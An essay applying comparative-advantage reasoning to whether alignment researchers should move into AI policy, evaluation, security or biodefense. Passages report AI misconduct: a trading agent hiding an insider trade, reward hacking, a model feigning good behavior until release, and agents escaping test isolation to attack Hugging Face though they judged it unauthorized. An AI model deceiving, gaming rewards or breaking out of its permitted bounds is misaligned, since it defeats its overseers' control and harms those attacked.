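# Should technical alignment researchers move into AI policy, evaluation, security and biodefense?

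## The question and how comparative advantage answers it

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Technical alignment researchers are trained in machine learning, and their daily work is much like other research in that field. They train or alter a model, measure how it behaves, find out why the run failed, and try again. Some do interpretability, which means studying the computations inside a network to learn what produces its behavior. Others build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies on them, or work on scalable oversight, the problem of checking a system that is smarter than its checkers. For example, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a mentor at MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research, offers a project on cheating in programming exercises. The model is trained with a broken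 grader that rewards it whenever no test fails, and the researcher looks for a way of training that keeps it from learning to cheat.

If ordinary training turns out to produce AI systems that do what their developers intend, another year of technical alignment research is worth less than it was, and alignment researchers have to decide whether to change fields. The obvious candidates are AI policy, evaluation, security and biodefense. People in AI policy draft, negotiate and advise on the rules for building and using AI. Evaluators run structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Security staff keep intruders, human or AI, out of the machines that store and run the models. People in biodefense work to prevent, detect and withstand biological attacks and pandemics.

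For many of these jobs, the rival candidate is a generalist who is good at managing, organizing, negotiating or communicating, and who may do the job just as well. So the question is whether training in machine learning makes a researcher more useful than that generalist, and by enough to justify giving up their research.

### If alignment turns out to be easy

Garriga-Alonso stated the condition bluntly in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), arguing that "intent-alignment is basically happening" as developers keep applying more optimization pressure and models mostly get better at following what developers want. He quit his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026).

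Garriga-Alonso bases his post on a few experiments and extensive experience with the models. In one experiment, the evaluation group Apollo Research gave a ChatGPT-powered trading agent an insider tip while its managers pressed it for results. The agent made the illegal trade and covered it up. Garriga-Alonso interprets this as a subordinate doing what its managers implied they wanted, and notes that system prompts strongly discouraging or encouraging the behavior moved its rate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. Cundy and Gleave trained simple detectors to spot lies and used their output as a training reward, which cut the model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso adds that models write out their reasoning, which mostly looks honest, and that nobody had caught a model using it to plan a takeover. He is "fairly convinced" but not certain, and would keep the obvious precautions.

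He lists, in no particular order, what people should worry about instead: animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, giving models a more detailed picture of human values, stopping any one person from seizing permanent power, economic incentives that destroy what people value, bioterrorism, and what happens to meaning when work goes away. He calls for investment in biodefense technology but says datacenter security is not really a problem. He does not ask who is suited to work on any of this. Being able to debug a training run gives someone no evident advantage in ending factory farming, and the post does not say whether it gives them one in biodefense.

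His own next step offers some evidence, though it is only one case. The projects he now offers include software that makes a model's output exactly reproducible and statistical tests of whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Both would help rivals verify each other's computing. That is a governance problem, but the part he chose is still machine-learning engineering, and he has kept a second line of projects on aligning future models.

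Many of his colleagues agree with the observation but not the inference. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that this is little evidence about later ones. So far a person can read through what a model did and see whether something is wrong, and alignment becomes hard when the work is too complex for that. Hubinger worries most about training models on long-running tasks in the real world, such as managing a business for profit. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and a model that picked up its own goals during it would have a reason to behave well until release. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. In late 2025 he still ranked it as the most concerning route,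 because developers had done too little training of that kind to produce the relevant evidence.

Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A smaller finding may be a bigger problem for Garriga-Alonso's thesis. He had written that every release seemed to reduce reward hacking, meaning cheating to earn a training reward, but OpenAI found elaborate forms of it becoming more frequent over a training run that fed into the model mainly responsible for the attack.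 In the thesis's favor, the agents were mainly trying to beat a test, and investigators could follow much of their reasoning afterwards. But in some of that reasoning the agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorized, and they went ahead. Experts still disagree. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

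The condition is unresolved, and it is also a matter of degree. Someone half persuaded by the post should value alignment research somewhat less, but not dismiss it. Any useful method for answering the career question has to take the value of alignment research as an input.

### Two people and two kinds of work

A person has an absolute advantage in some kind of work if they can produce more of it than another person in the same time. The opportunity cost of a job is the value of the best alternative given up by taking it. A person has a comparative advantage in work they can do at a lower opportunity cost than another person, even if the other person is better at it. David Ricardo worked this out in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a neighbor that makes everything more efficiently, and the same arithmetic applies to people.

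Suppose a researcher can produce either 10 units of alignment research or 6 of policy work in a year, while a generalist can produce either 1 unit of alignment research or 4 of policy work.

| | Research, if a full year goes to it | Policy work, if a full year goes to it | Research given up per unit of policy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 10 | 6 | 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67 |
| Generalist | 1 | 4 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

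The researcher has the absolute advantage, being better at both research and policy work. But the researcher gives up 1.67 units of research for each unit of policy work, while the generalist gives up only a quarter of a unit, so the generalist has the comparative advantage in policy.

People sometimes stop there and conclude that the researcher should stay put. That is too quick, because opportunity costs only settle who should go into policy *first*. Whether the researcher should follow depends on what research is worth. Let *v* be the value of one unit of research, counted in units of policy work. The generalist does more good in policy for any *v* below 4. For the researcher, a year of research is worth 10*v* and a year of policy work is worth 6. If policy jobs are open to all, so that nobody's arrival costs anyone else a place, the researcher should move when

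10*v* < 6, which means *v* < 0.6.

At *v* = 1, the two do best by dividing the work, which yields 10 + 4 = 14, compared with 6 + 4 = 10 if both work in policy. At *v* = 0.5, dividing the work yields 5 + 4 = 9 and both working in policy still yields 10, so the researcher should move to policy.

Now suppose there is a single policy job, that one of the two must fill it, and that the other does research. If the researcher takes the job, the pair produces 6 + *v*. If the generalist takes it, they produce 4 + 10*v*. The researcher should take the job only when

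6 + *v* > 4 + 10*v*, so 2 > 9*v*, which means *v* < 2/9, or about 0.22.

If the researcher takes the job, the pair does two more units of policy work and nine fewer units of research. At *v* = 0.5, the researcher should move with open jobs but stay with only one job, because the pair's total value is then 6.5 if the researcher takes it and 9 if the researcher stays. The answer changes only because the number of jobs does, since both people's abilities and everyone's opinion of alignment are the same in the two cases.

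The gap between the two thresholds comes from counterfactual impact, which is what a person achieves in a job minus what the next candidate would have achieved. In the single job, the researcher produces 6 units of policy output and presumably feels correspondingly useful, but the counterfactual impact is 2 units because the next candidate would have produced 4.

*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reasons in the same way. It uses "comparative advantage" a little differently, to mean the job in which a person has the most impact once others' choices are taken into account, but its two-person example has the same structure. Both people should take the same kind of work if there is room for both, and different kinds if each role has only one place. In a real case, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named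 Matt each considered either running 80,000 Hours or taking a well-paid job to fund it. The comparison was easy because Todd looked like the better manager, Matt looked like the better earner, and the organization needed only one chief executive.

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such situations are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. That seems a fair warning about the single-job calculation, because an applicant usually does not know who else has applied, let alone what the others will do if they are rejected. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the people who hire how good the next-best candidate is and where that candidate would go instead.

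### What would change the answer

Nobody has measured the researcher's policy output, which is set here at 6 compared with a generalist's 4, and the answer changes a good deal with it. If that output is *p*, the open-jobs threshold is *p*/10 and the single-job threshold is (*p* − 4)/9.

| Researcher's policy output (the generalist's is 4) | Move, with open jobs, if *v* is below | Move, with a single job, if *v* is below |
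|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | never |
| 4 | 0.40 | never |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 0.89 |

A researcher who is no better at a policy job than the generalist should not compete with them for any post as long as research has any value. If a post would otherwise stay empty, even a researcher who is somewhat worse than the generalist should take it, provided research is worth little enough. If a job depends on machine-learning knowledge and the researcher is three times as productive in it as the generalist, moving makes sense even when a unit of research is worth nearly as much as a unit of policy work. Policy, evaluation, security and biodefense surely all contain both jobs that depend on this knowledge and jobs that don't, so a single answer is unlikely to be right for alignment researchers in general.

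The number of unfilled jobs matters because it determines what happens to the generalist who loses out. If the generalist then does something worth *w* units of policy work, the researcher should take the job when 6 + *w* > 4 + 10*v*, or *v* < (2 + *w*)/10. If the generalist finds an equally good policy job, *w* is 4 and the threshold returns to 0.6, as if jobs were open to all. If the generalist leaves the field and does nothing of value to it, *w* is 0 and the threshold drops to 0.2. Claims that these fields are short of people therefore matter a lot to the argument. Vacancies without applicants are a reason to move, but if a field has plenty of applicants and no money for posts, that is a reason to stay, even if its members say it is understaffed.

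Vacancies also differ in value. 80,000 Hours expects a community to get much of the benefit of a specialty from its first couple of specialists, who can advise everyone else. On that view, the first machine-learning expert in a ministry is worth far more than the tenth, and a researcher's value of 6 might instead be 12 in one office and 3 in another.

The remaining variable is *v*, the value of the work left behind, which depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit of research is worth 0.1 units of policy work if alignment is easy and 2 if it is hard. Someone who gives probability *q* to "easy" should then value research at 0.1*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − 1.9*q*. That falls below 0.6 only when *q* exceeds about 74%, and below 2/9 only when *q* exceeds about 94%. Being "fairly convinced" that alignment is easy might therefore justify moving into an open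 job, but probably not taking the only job from a capable generalist. The example also ignores the drawbacks of changing career, which push the required confidence higher.

A fall in estimated risk does not necessarily mean that *v* is low, either. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A 5% chance of extinction would still leave a great deal for research to do, provided that one more researcher can reduce it. People who have thought about the problem for years continue to change their minds about how much effort it still deserves. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged statements on dividing money and effort between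 the two, and each persuaded the other on many points.

Another difficulty is that *v* is a ratio, and an event can change both its numerator and its denominator. The Hugging Face attack was evidence that alignment research is worth more than Garriga-Alonso supposed, but it was equally good evidence for the value of evaluation and security, two of the fields a researcher would leave alignment to join.

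## The case that AI policy needs technically trained people

Career advisers, and technologists who have moved into policy themselves, think a researcher would get much more done in a policy job than the generalist who would otherwise have it. They argue that rules for AI succeed or fail on technical details, which few of the people who write and enforce the rules understand well. In their view, people who do understand these details assume that policy is not for them and don't apply, so each one who moves should make a big difference.

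### Rules that outrun the technology

The claim about technical details has the best evidence. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compares what AI laws and policy documents from the EU, the US and China require with what anyone knew how to do at the time. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. But regulators had no way to check whether somebody was training such a model. The act also requires developers to evaluate these models using standardized, state-of-the-art protocols, but for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed. China's rules tell recommendation services to keep their algorithms oriented toward "mainstream values", which no known training method could guarantee.

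Other rules leave the details for later. *Techies Wanted* is a post a contractor wrote in 2024 and early 2025 for Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, then called Open Philanthropy. Its main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025. The order told agencies to produce guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but didn't specify what these should contain. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have relied on legal liability and left companies to devise their own safety policies. The contractor doesn't object to either approach, but points out that somebody still has to work out the specifics, which nobody had done.

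This is good evidence that AI policy needs technical work, but weaker evidence that technical people should take policy jobs. If regulators can't detect a large training run, someone should invent a way to detect one, but they could do that from a university. Reuel and colleagues argue separately that governments also need more technical staff.

### How scarce technical people are

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on staffing is thin. Their main figure is that fewer than 1% of people finishing AI PhDs in the US went into government, while over 65% went to companies and more than 25% stayed in academia. It comes from a survey published in 2017, well before the current wave of government hiring. It also shows only where PhD graduates go, and a ministry with no PhDs may still have capable engineers or good outside advisers.

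The rest of the evidence is testimony. *Techies Wanted* reports that some influential policymakers did not understand what "open sourcing" a model means, or how easily a user can remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). One of them reportedly did not know that fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the computing power of the original training, and came to favor restrictions on releasing some models openly after learning this. The story is secondhand, but if it is true, learning one technical fact changed an influential policymaker's position on a current policy question.

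Lennart Heim is the best-known example of a technologist who moved into AI policy. He trained as a computer engineer and built embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. He worried about AI but thought he could only contribute better AI chips, which seemed harmful. Then he noticed how steeply the computing power used in AI training was rising, searched for work on what this meant for policy, and found very little. For a while he assumed that nobody covered the topic because it was unimportant. By 2023 he was researching it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that think tanks, governments and AI companies' governance teams all lacked technical talent.

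Two years later the field had grown considerably. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) told 200 to 300 people at a technical AI policy meeting in Washington that the subject had been niche when he started. He still thought there were "not that many adults in the room", and cited the reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained a strong model on about 2,000 chips while American companies were talking about 100,000. Many people concluded that computing power no longer mattered and that export controls on chips were pointless. Heim thought the result was fairly predictable and the conclusion was wrong. He also said that Washington is no "efficient market", meaning that a huge problem can exist there with nobody working on it.

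If the first specialists in a field contribute the most, growth on this scale should have reduced how much each additional specialist contributes, unless the need for them grew just as fast. Heim believes the need did grow that fast, but he offers no measure of it.

Some people reject the premise that AI policy needs technically trained people. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argues that officials already defer too much to well-credentialed technologists and give them too large a role in leading AI policy. Officials could be too deferential to prominent technologists and still lack technical staff. For example, a Senate committee may hear from several famous computer scientists while the staffer drafting the bill has nobody to ask what fine-tuning costs.

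### What the jobs ask for

In its 2024 newsletter article *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, 80,000 Hours admitted that its enthusiasm for alignment research had sometimes left technical readers thinking such research was the main path open to them. It argued that these readers might be underrating what they could do in policy. Experts in Washington had said that policy employers can be very keen on credentials that some might consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning.

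By 2026 the advice was stronger. In *Technical governance*, 80,000 Hours recommends the path outright and describes far more open roles than people qualified to fill them. As an example of the need, it cites US export rules on chips, which Nvidia got around by changing one specification. It says applicants should be comfortable with numbers, able to follow a machine-learning paper and ideally able to program, but they needn't be at the research frontier. Several of the experts it consulted especially valued people who can act as a "bridge", for example by explaining to a senator's staffer why a model is hard to protect from theft. For policy work in government and the less technical organizations, 80,000 Hours considers political and bureaucratic skills as important as technical ones. It also warns that the pay is well below industry's, the jobs are less secure, and some involve more writing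 and talking about technology than building it.

Heim told Wiblin and Harris that much of his job is translation. He talks to engineers, works out what their answers mean for governance, and takes the result to policy people.

The jobs vary widely in how much technical knowledge they need. Some fall under technical AI governance, which a 2025 talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Others are ordinary policy jobs where technical knowledge helps. *Techies Wanted* covers both kinds and advises on who would suit each.

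| Work | Example | Background that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen | Programming, machine-learning experience, good experimental design |
| Governing computing power | Chips that keep track of how much they are used | Chip design, electrical engineering, cryptography |
| Cybersecurity | Keeping a model from being stolen | Software engineering and a security mindset |
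| Making rules less costly | A platform for studying a model without receiving a copy | Research for some projects, software engineering for others |
| Forecasting | Estimating how fast AI capabilities will grow | Strong analysis; computer science or statistics often helps |
| Think-tank research | Proposals that lawmakers can adopt | For technical topics, a computer science degree with a couple of AI classes |
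| Congressional staff | Drafting bills for a member of a relevant committee | Adequate social and political skills; a technical background helps |

Only evaluation clearly calls for the work alignment researchers already do. Someone who studies the inside of neural networks is not a chip designer, and the think-tank job is open to anyone with the right undergraduate degree. Most positions in the US executive branch also require citizenship, and many require a security clearance, so many foreign researchers can't take them, however skilled they are.

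### Literacy is not research experience

The advisers say that modest credentials are enough, which they mean as encouragement, but this weakens the case for moving *alignment researchers* in particular. If a bachelor's degree in computer science is enough, the job requires technical literacy, and several years of alignment research add little to that. A software engineer, a recent graduate or a generalist who has studied the subject seriously could take the job without leaving a gap in alignment research. The policymaker who misunderstood fine-tuning, for example, needed one sentence of explanation that many people could have given.

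In the earlier example with a single policy job, the researcher should take it only if *v*, the value of a unit of research, is below 0.22. Suppose that some months of study raise the generalist's policy output from 4 units to 5.5, against the researcher's 6. The condition then becomes

6 + *v* > 5.5 + 10*v*, so 0.5 > 9*v*, which means *v* < 0.06 or so.

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The easier it is for others to learn the technical material a job requires, the weaker the case for giving that job to someone with a rarer skill.

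In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Miles Brundage (2024), who managed policy researchers at OpenAI at the time, dislikes the label "non-technical" and treats technical ability as a loose cluster of skills that people can learn. The most important is an intuitive sense of what current systems can do, which comes from experimenting with a lot of them. Others include coding, mathematics and knowing who is working on what. He expects diminishing returns in each, so someone starting from zero gains the most from learning the basics. No formal credential would assure him that a candidate would add value, and his team included people trained in political science, law, economics and philosophy as well as computer science.

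Heim told Wiblin and Harris that learning the technical material first and governance afterward is easier than the reverse. But he was advising people under 30 on what to study, and he told them not to get too attached to their specific knowledge, because what transfers is the way engineers solve problems. His advice therefore supports hiring engineers in general, rather than alignment researchers in particular. In the same interview he said that AI governance can absorb all kinds of talent, whereas technical safety research is hard to start without the right background. By Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, this is a reason for people with that background to stay in that research, at least while it is valuable.

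The objection no longer holds if there are more jobs than candidates, and the threshold then returns to 0.6. 80,000 Hours says there are. That is a little hard to reconcile with the low bar, since universities produce large numbers of computer science graduates. If jobs still go unfilled, candidates probably lack something other than technical knowledge, such as willingness to accept the pay or an ability to work in a bureaucracy. Brundage's impression in 2024 was that there were too many junior AI policy researchers, with many applicants for each job, and too few senior people who could run their own research and supervise others. An alignment researcher who applies for a junior job is therefore likely to face capable competitors.

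### Where depth matters

The best reply is that literacy is enough only when somebody already knows the answer. Anyone who has read the right paper can tell a committee what fine-tuning costs, but nobody can look up how to test whether a model deceives its users, because researchers haven't settled what to measure. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, a post by a member of the AI research group Transluce, describes public measures of deception and similar behavior as poor or missing, and adds that METR often spends person-months on a single suite of tests. An evaluator has to turn a vague worry into an experiment, notice when the result is an artifact of the setup, and start again, much as alignment researchers do in their daily work. 80,000 Hours agrees that technical governance research requires many of the same skills as AI safety research.

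A second kind of technical depth is knowing how developers train large models in practice. Heim said that when he writes policy, he needs details such as how many chips a training cluster has, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Companies treat much of this as confidential, so he was especially eager to recruit people who had worked at the labs. Some alignment researchers have that experience, but so do many engineers who never worked on alignment.

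Reuel and colleagues give an example from aviation that supports the reply more strongly than they spell out. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX. The program was wrongly classed as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny, and investigators later implicated it in two fatal crashes. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. The agency had technically literate staff, but it lacked people who understood that particular system well enough to question its classification. An AI regulator deciding which models count as high-risk could make the same mistake even if its staff were all computer science graduates.

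So the case for moving is good for a narrower set of jobs than the advisers usually describe: research jobs on ill-defined questions, and posts in which someone has to judge a developer's technical claims without being able to look up the answer. Generalists are seldom serious candidates for these jobs, and an alignment researcher who takes one may hardly be leaving research, particularly at an evaluation group. The shortage of senior people that Brundage described also supports the case for moving, since a researcher who has led projects and supervised others already has part of what he was looking for, though not yet the policy knowledge.

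Even in policy, nobody has measured what technical recruits achieve compared with generalists in similar posts. 80,000 Hours relies largely on conversations with experts, while Heim and Brundage draw on their own careers, which Brundage warns may have biased him. These sources are also not fully independent. Heim commented on drafts of the 2026 review, and 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving, which commissioned *Techies Wanted*, as its main funder. People who moved into policy and disliked it are less likely to give career advice. Heim thinks technologists who go to Congress on the TechCongress fellowship often leave because companies such as Google offer them more comfortable jobs.

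### Who would use the tools

A software engineer who went into AI policy agrees that governance needs technical people, especially to make rules enforceable, but objects that proposals for new tools tend to leave out who would use them. A regulator could use a system for monitoring data centers to enforce a safety rule, but a government could also use it to watch its opponents. Someone has to decide which institutions get the tool, guard against conflicts of interest and find a legal basis for using it on companies that haven't volunteered. The engineer worries that technical people will end up serving other people's aims without asking about them, and proposes that they ask who will use a tool before building it and tell decision-makers what it is likely to lead to as well as whether it works.

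Some advocates acknowledge that technical work can be misused. *Techies Wanted* warns that evaluations done inside AI companies could serve mainly to make dangerous products look safe. Heim, who would like data centers to have an emergency off switch, conceded to Wiblin and Harris that the wrong people, or an AI system, might press it. An engineer can build the switch, but deciding who may press it takes knowledge of institutions and the people who run them, and an alignment researcher starts with no advantage over a generalist in that area.

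## The case that generalists and political operators are scarcer

Many people who hire for AI safety organizations have little trouble finding researchers but struggle to find people who can run a program, persuade a minister or hold a coalition together. They think the field has trained many researchers and neglected nearly everyone else. If they are right, a researcher who moves into policy will often compete with people who are better at the job.

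### Who applies for the jobs

Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that train people for AI safety work, made this case in April 2026 in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They expected around 20 fellowships in technical and policy research to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with around 300 people in about seven fellowships for other kinds of work. Many organizations told them that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract hundreds of applicants, but often five or fewer meet the basic requirements.

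The fellowship figures are the two organizations' own count. The applicant figures rest on their hiring experience and on anecdotes from organizations they know. They had also talked to about 30 senior leaders over six months. The same post announced their new three-month program for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But Kairos also runs SPAR, the field's largest research training program, so it would benefit from a shortage of researchers too.

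The fellowship figures don't show a shortage by themselves. There are seven or eight research fellows for each non-research fellow, but the same organizations estimate that the field employs a few thousand researchers and only a few hundred other people. Programs that trained people in proportion to existing jobs would produce a similar ratio. But Christopher Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, described a broad consensus that research is not the field's most neglected career, even though almost all entry programs prepare people for it.

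The applicant figures are better evidence, but they depend on what "qualified" means. Kairos and Constellation looked for commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They think an experienced accountant or lawyer can do well without knowing the field, but a program manager has to know it well enough to spot opportunities. So the hundreds of rejected applicants may include many good managers who know little about AI safety. If most applicants fail because they lack commitment or knowledge, alignment researchers, who already have both, are among the few people who could fill the jobs. Kairos and Constellation don't report how many applicants failed each requirement.

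Their list of hard-to-fill roles also includes technical founders and senior operations staff who know cybersecurity. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, adds senior researchers who could mentor juniors. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* attributes the problem to a failure to match people with jobs, since many skilled candidates want to work but can't find a role.

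### Three or four researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws until it ran out of money. In his series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he estimated that the US had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He classified people by the job titles on organizations' websites and LinkedIn pages, and divided support staff between the two groups in proportion. He left out government employees and his own ten staff. He didn't publish the list, but offered it to people with a good reason to see it. Because some researchers also talk to policymakers, he made a second calculation that assumed all researchers spend a tenth of their time doing so and are half as effective as professional advocates. That still gave about 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

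Green-Lowe thinks this ratio is backwards, and uses a building site as an analogy. One full-time surveyor among 1,000 builders is well worth having, because better plans help everyone else. But if the site has one carpenter and five surveyors, a sixth surveyor adds almost nothing. Even a brilliant surveyor would get more houses built there by spending six months learning carpentry and then six months working as the second carpenter.

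Some algebra makes the argument more precise. Suppose there are *A* advocates, each of whom achieves an amount *e*, and governance research helps only by raising *e*. Another advocate of average ability adds *e*. Another researcher, whose work raises each advocate's achievement by Δ*e*, adds *A* × Δ*e*. The researcher therefore adds more only if

*A* × Δ*e* > *e*, which means Δ*e*/*e* > 1/*A*.

With 56 advocates, the next researcher's papers would have to make each advocate about 1.8% more effective to match the value of adding one more, compared with 0.1% if there were 1,000. If the researcher would be only half as good as the average advocate, the 1.8% falls to 0.9%, which is still a lot for one person's papers to achieve. So Green-Lowe can consistently say that researchers tend to make weaker advocates and that they should move anyway.

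This argument supports moving, but into work that doesn't use a researcher's technical skill. Green-Lowe met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and a district office director who wanted help explaining what a data center is. Helping these people doesn't require having trained a model. In Green-Lowe's experience, the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and quickly sense what they feel, which he thinks is uncommon among people who choose advanced research. A lawyer or campaigner who had read up on AI could do the job at least as well, and he recommends paying headhunters to find such people.

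His argument also applies to governance researchers, whose work he thinks matters only if it reaches a lawmaker. He left technical alignment researchers out of the count. An AI company can adopt a better training method without help from Congress, so the 1.8% threshold can't be used to judge the value of alignment research.

### Ideas or political will

Kairos and Constellation believe there are now more good technical and policy ideas than governments and AI companies have the will and organization to carry out. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues this at greatest length in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does the kind of advocacy he recommends, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

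Segerie's main evidence is that companies and governments neglect precautions they already know about. The nonprofit SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave the best company 35%. A company that copied every good practice its rivals use would score 59%. Experts have long recommended that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the US government's AI action plan mentions the idea, but Segerie finds that no law requires it.

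Segerie blames this on a lack of conversation. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never seriously discussed catastrophic risk from AI with anyone. In 2023, senior officials of the European Commission held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups. A single meeting also tends to have little effect. In a study of doorstep canvassing that he cites, ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He would therefore like at least one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three.

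The evidence shows that political will is a bottleneck, but not that research has stopped being one. DNA screening is held back by the lack of a law. But Reuel and colleagues found that nobody had devised a suitable test for many of the evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires, and lobbying won't produce one. Even in SaferAI's ratings, a company that combined the best practices of all the companies would still fall 41 points short of full marks, and some of those points may depend on work that nobody has done yet.

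Segerie accepts part of this. He would keep funding research that helps advocates, and all his presentations to policymakers include the same experimental paper on misaligned behavior in leading models. He also wants engineers to build a shared library of safeguards that any AI company could install. Alignment researchers could do both kinds of work without becoming advocates.

People who agree that politics matters most still disagree about whose help they need. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues for a broad popular movement, on the grounds that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over AI companies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with large groups of voters, which is work for organizers. But the commentator Anton Leicht told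 Transformer he worries that a clumsy popular movement could ruin two of the field's strongest assets, expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. If he is right, researchers bring credibility to politics that organizers can't replace.

### If alignment is easy

Segerie's argument depends on a high risk that AI systems will take control from people. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, fears that hasty regulation would lock in bad rules, and Segerie attributes their disagreement mainly to Ball's lower estimate of the danger. If the chance of a takeover is about 50%, as Segerie supposes in his reply, the risk of waiting is far greater than the risk of a bad law.

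A researcher who leaves alignment because ordinary training seems to work presumably thinks an AI takeover is much less likely. On that view, campaigning against a takeover has lost value along with alignment research, so the case for political work has to rest on other dangers.

Michael Dickens (2025) argues in *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* that if AI transforms the world within ten years, research won't solve these problems in time. They include misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems, the gradual loss of human influence, malevolent actors and moral error. He says nobody can tell how much progress they are making on them, and some resemble philosophical questions that have barely advanced in 300 years. Most research addresses only one of the problems, but getting any of them wrong could be catastrophic.

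He considers four alternatives:

- studying which strategy to pursue;
- pausing AI development;
- building human-level AI, then using it to work on the problems before going any further;
- finding out how to make a superintelligence solve them.

Dickens favors a pause, though he doubts anyone can achieve one and isn't sure it would help. One commenter replied that most of the problems look solvable, and that getting AI to respect animals is more a matter of governance. Another thought a superintelligence with good values would solve the rest. Dickens answered that almost everyone in alignment is trying to make AI do what people want, which is different from making it work out what is right and do it.

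The argument is most convincing for the philosophical problems. It is weaker for misuse, because a security team can test whether an intruder gets in, and a biodefense team can test whether a filter stops a virus. It favors political operators only if a pause is the best alternative, since campaigning for one takes negotiators and organizers. Another alternative, making a superintelligence good at moral philosophy, is largely a machine-learning problem, and Dickens knows of nobody working on it full-time.

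### Learning the technology or learning the politics

Enisa Ismaili and colleagues, who were trying to enter AI safety as generalists, asked senior staff at AI safety organizations about hiring in 2026. Several thought that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgment, outside contacts and experience of organizations take years, sometimes decades, to build. One organization hired a senior professional with no background in the field to deal with outside institutions. That person learned the context within weeks and made the organization much more effective. Another organization had people without operations experience running operations as if it were research, and had to correct their work and give them more training.

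The evidence is thin. It consists of seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from organizations that work on governance or on bringing people into the field. The interviewers hope to set up a program for generalists. The head of one small research organization said finding generalists was not a major problem. One participant thought research managers need to know the research, while another thought seniority matters more. A reader of the results doubted that anyone can learn the field in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring.

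Kairos and Constellation, by contrast, put more weight on knowledge of AI safety, and have found that motivated junior people can learn generalist work fairly quickly. If they are right, an alignment researcher is a promising candidate. The researcher is less promising if the people Ismaili interviewed are right that a lobbyist can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while a researcher would need years to gain a lobbyist's experience. The researcher would also be up against professional lobbyists. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though most also work on other issues.

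Time matters here. In the earlier example, a researcher produces 10 units of research a year and a generalist produces 4 units of policy work. Suppose that the researcher produces 1 unit of political work in the first year after moving, and one more each year until reaching the generalist's 4. Over five years that comes to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 units, compared with 50 units of research. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the researcher should move when

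14 > 50*v*, which means *v* < 0.28,

where *v* is again the value of a unit of research, counted in units of policy work. Over two years the researcher produces only 3 units, compared with 20 units of research, and *v* has to be below 0.15. The numbers are invented, but someone who expects the decisive events within two years has less reason to learn a new profession.

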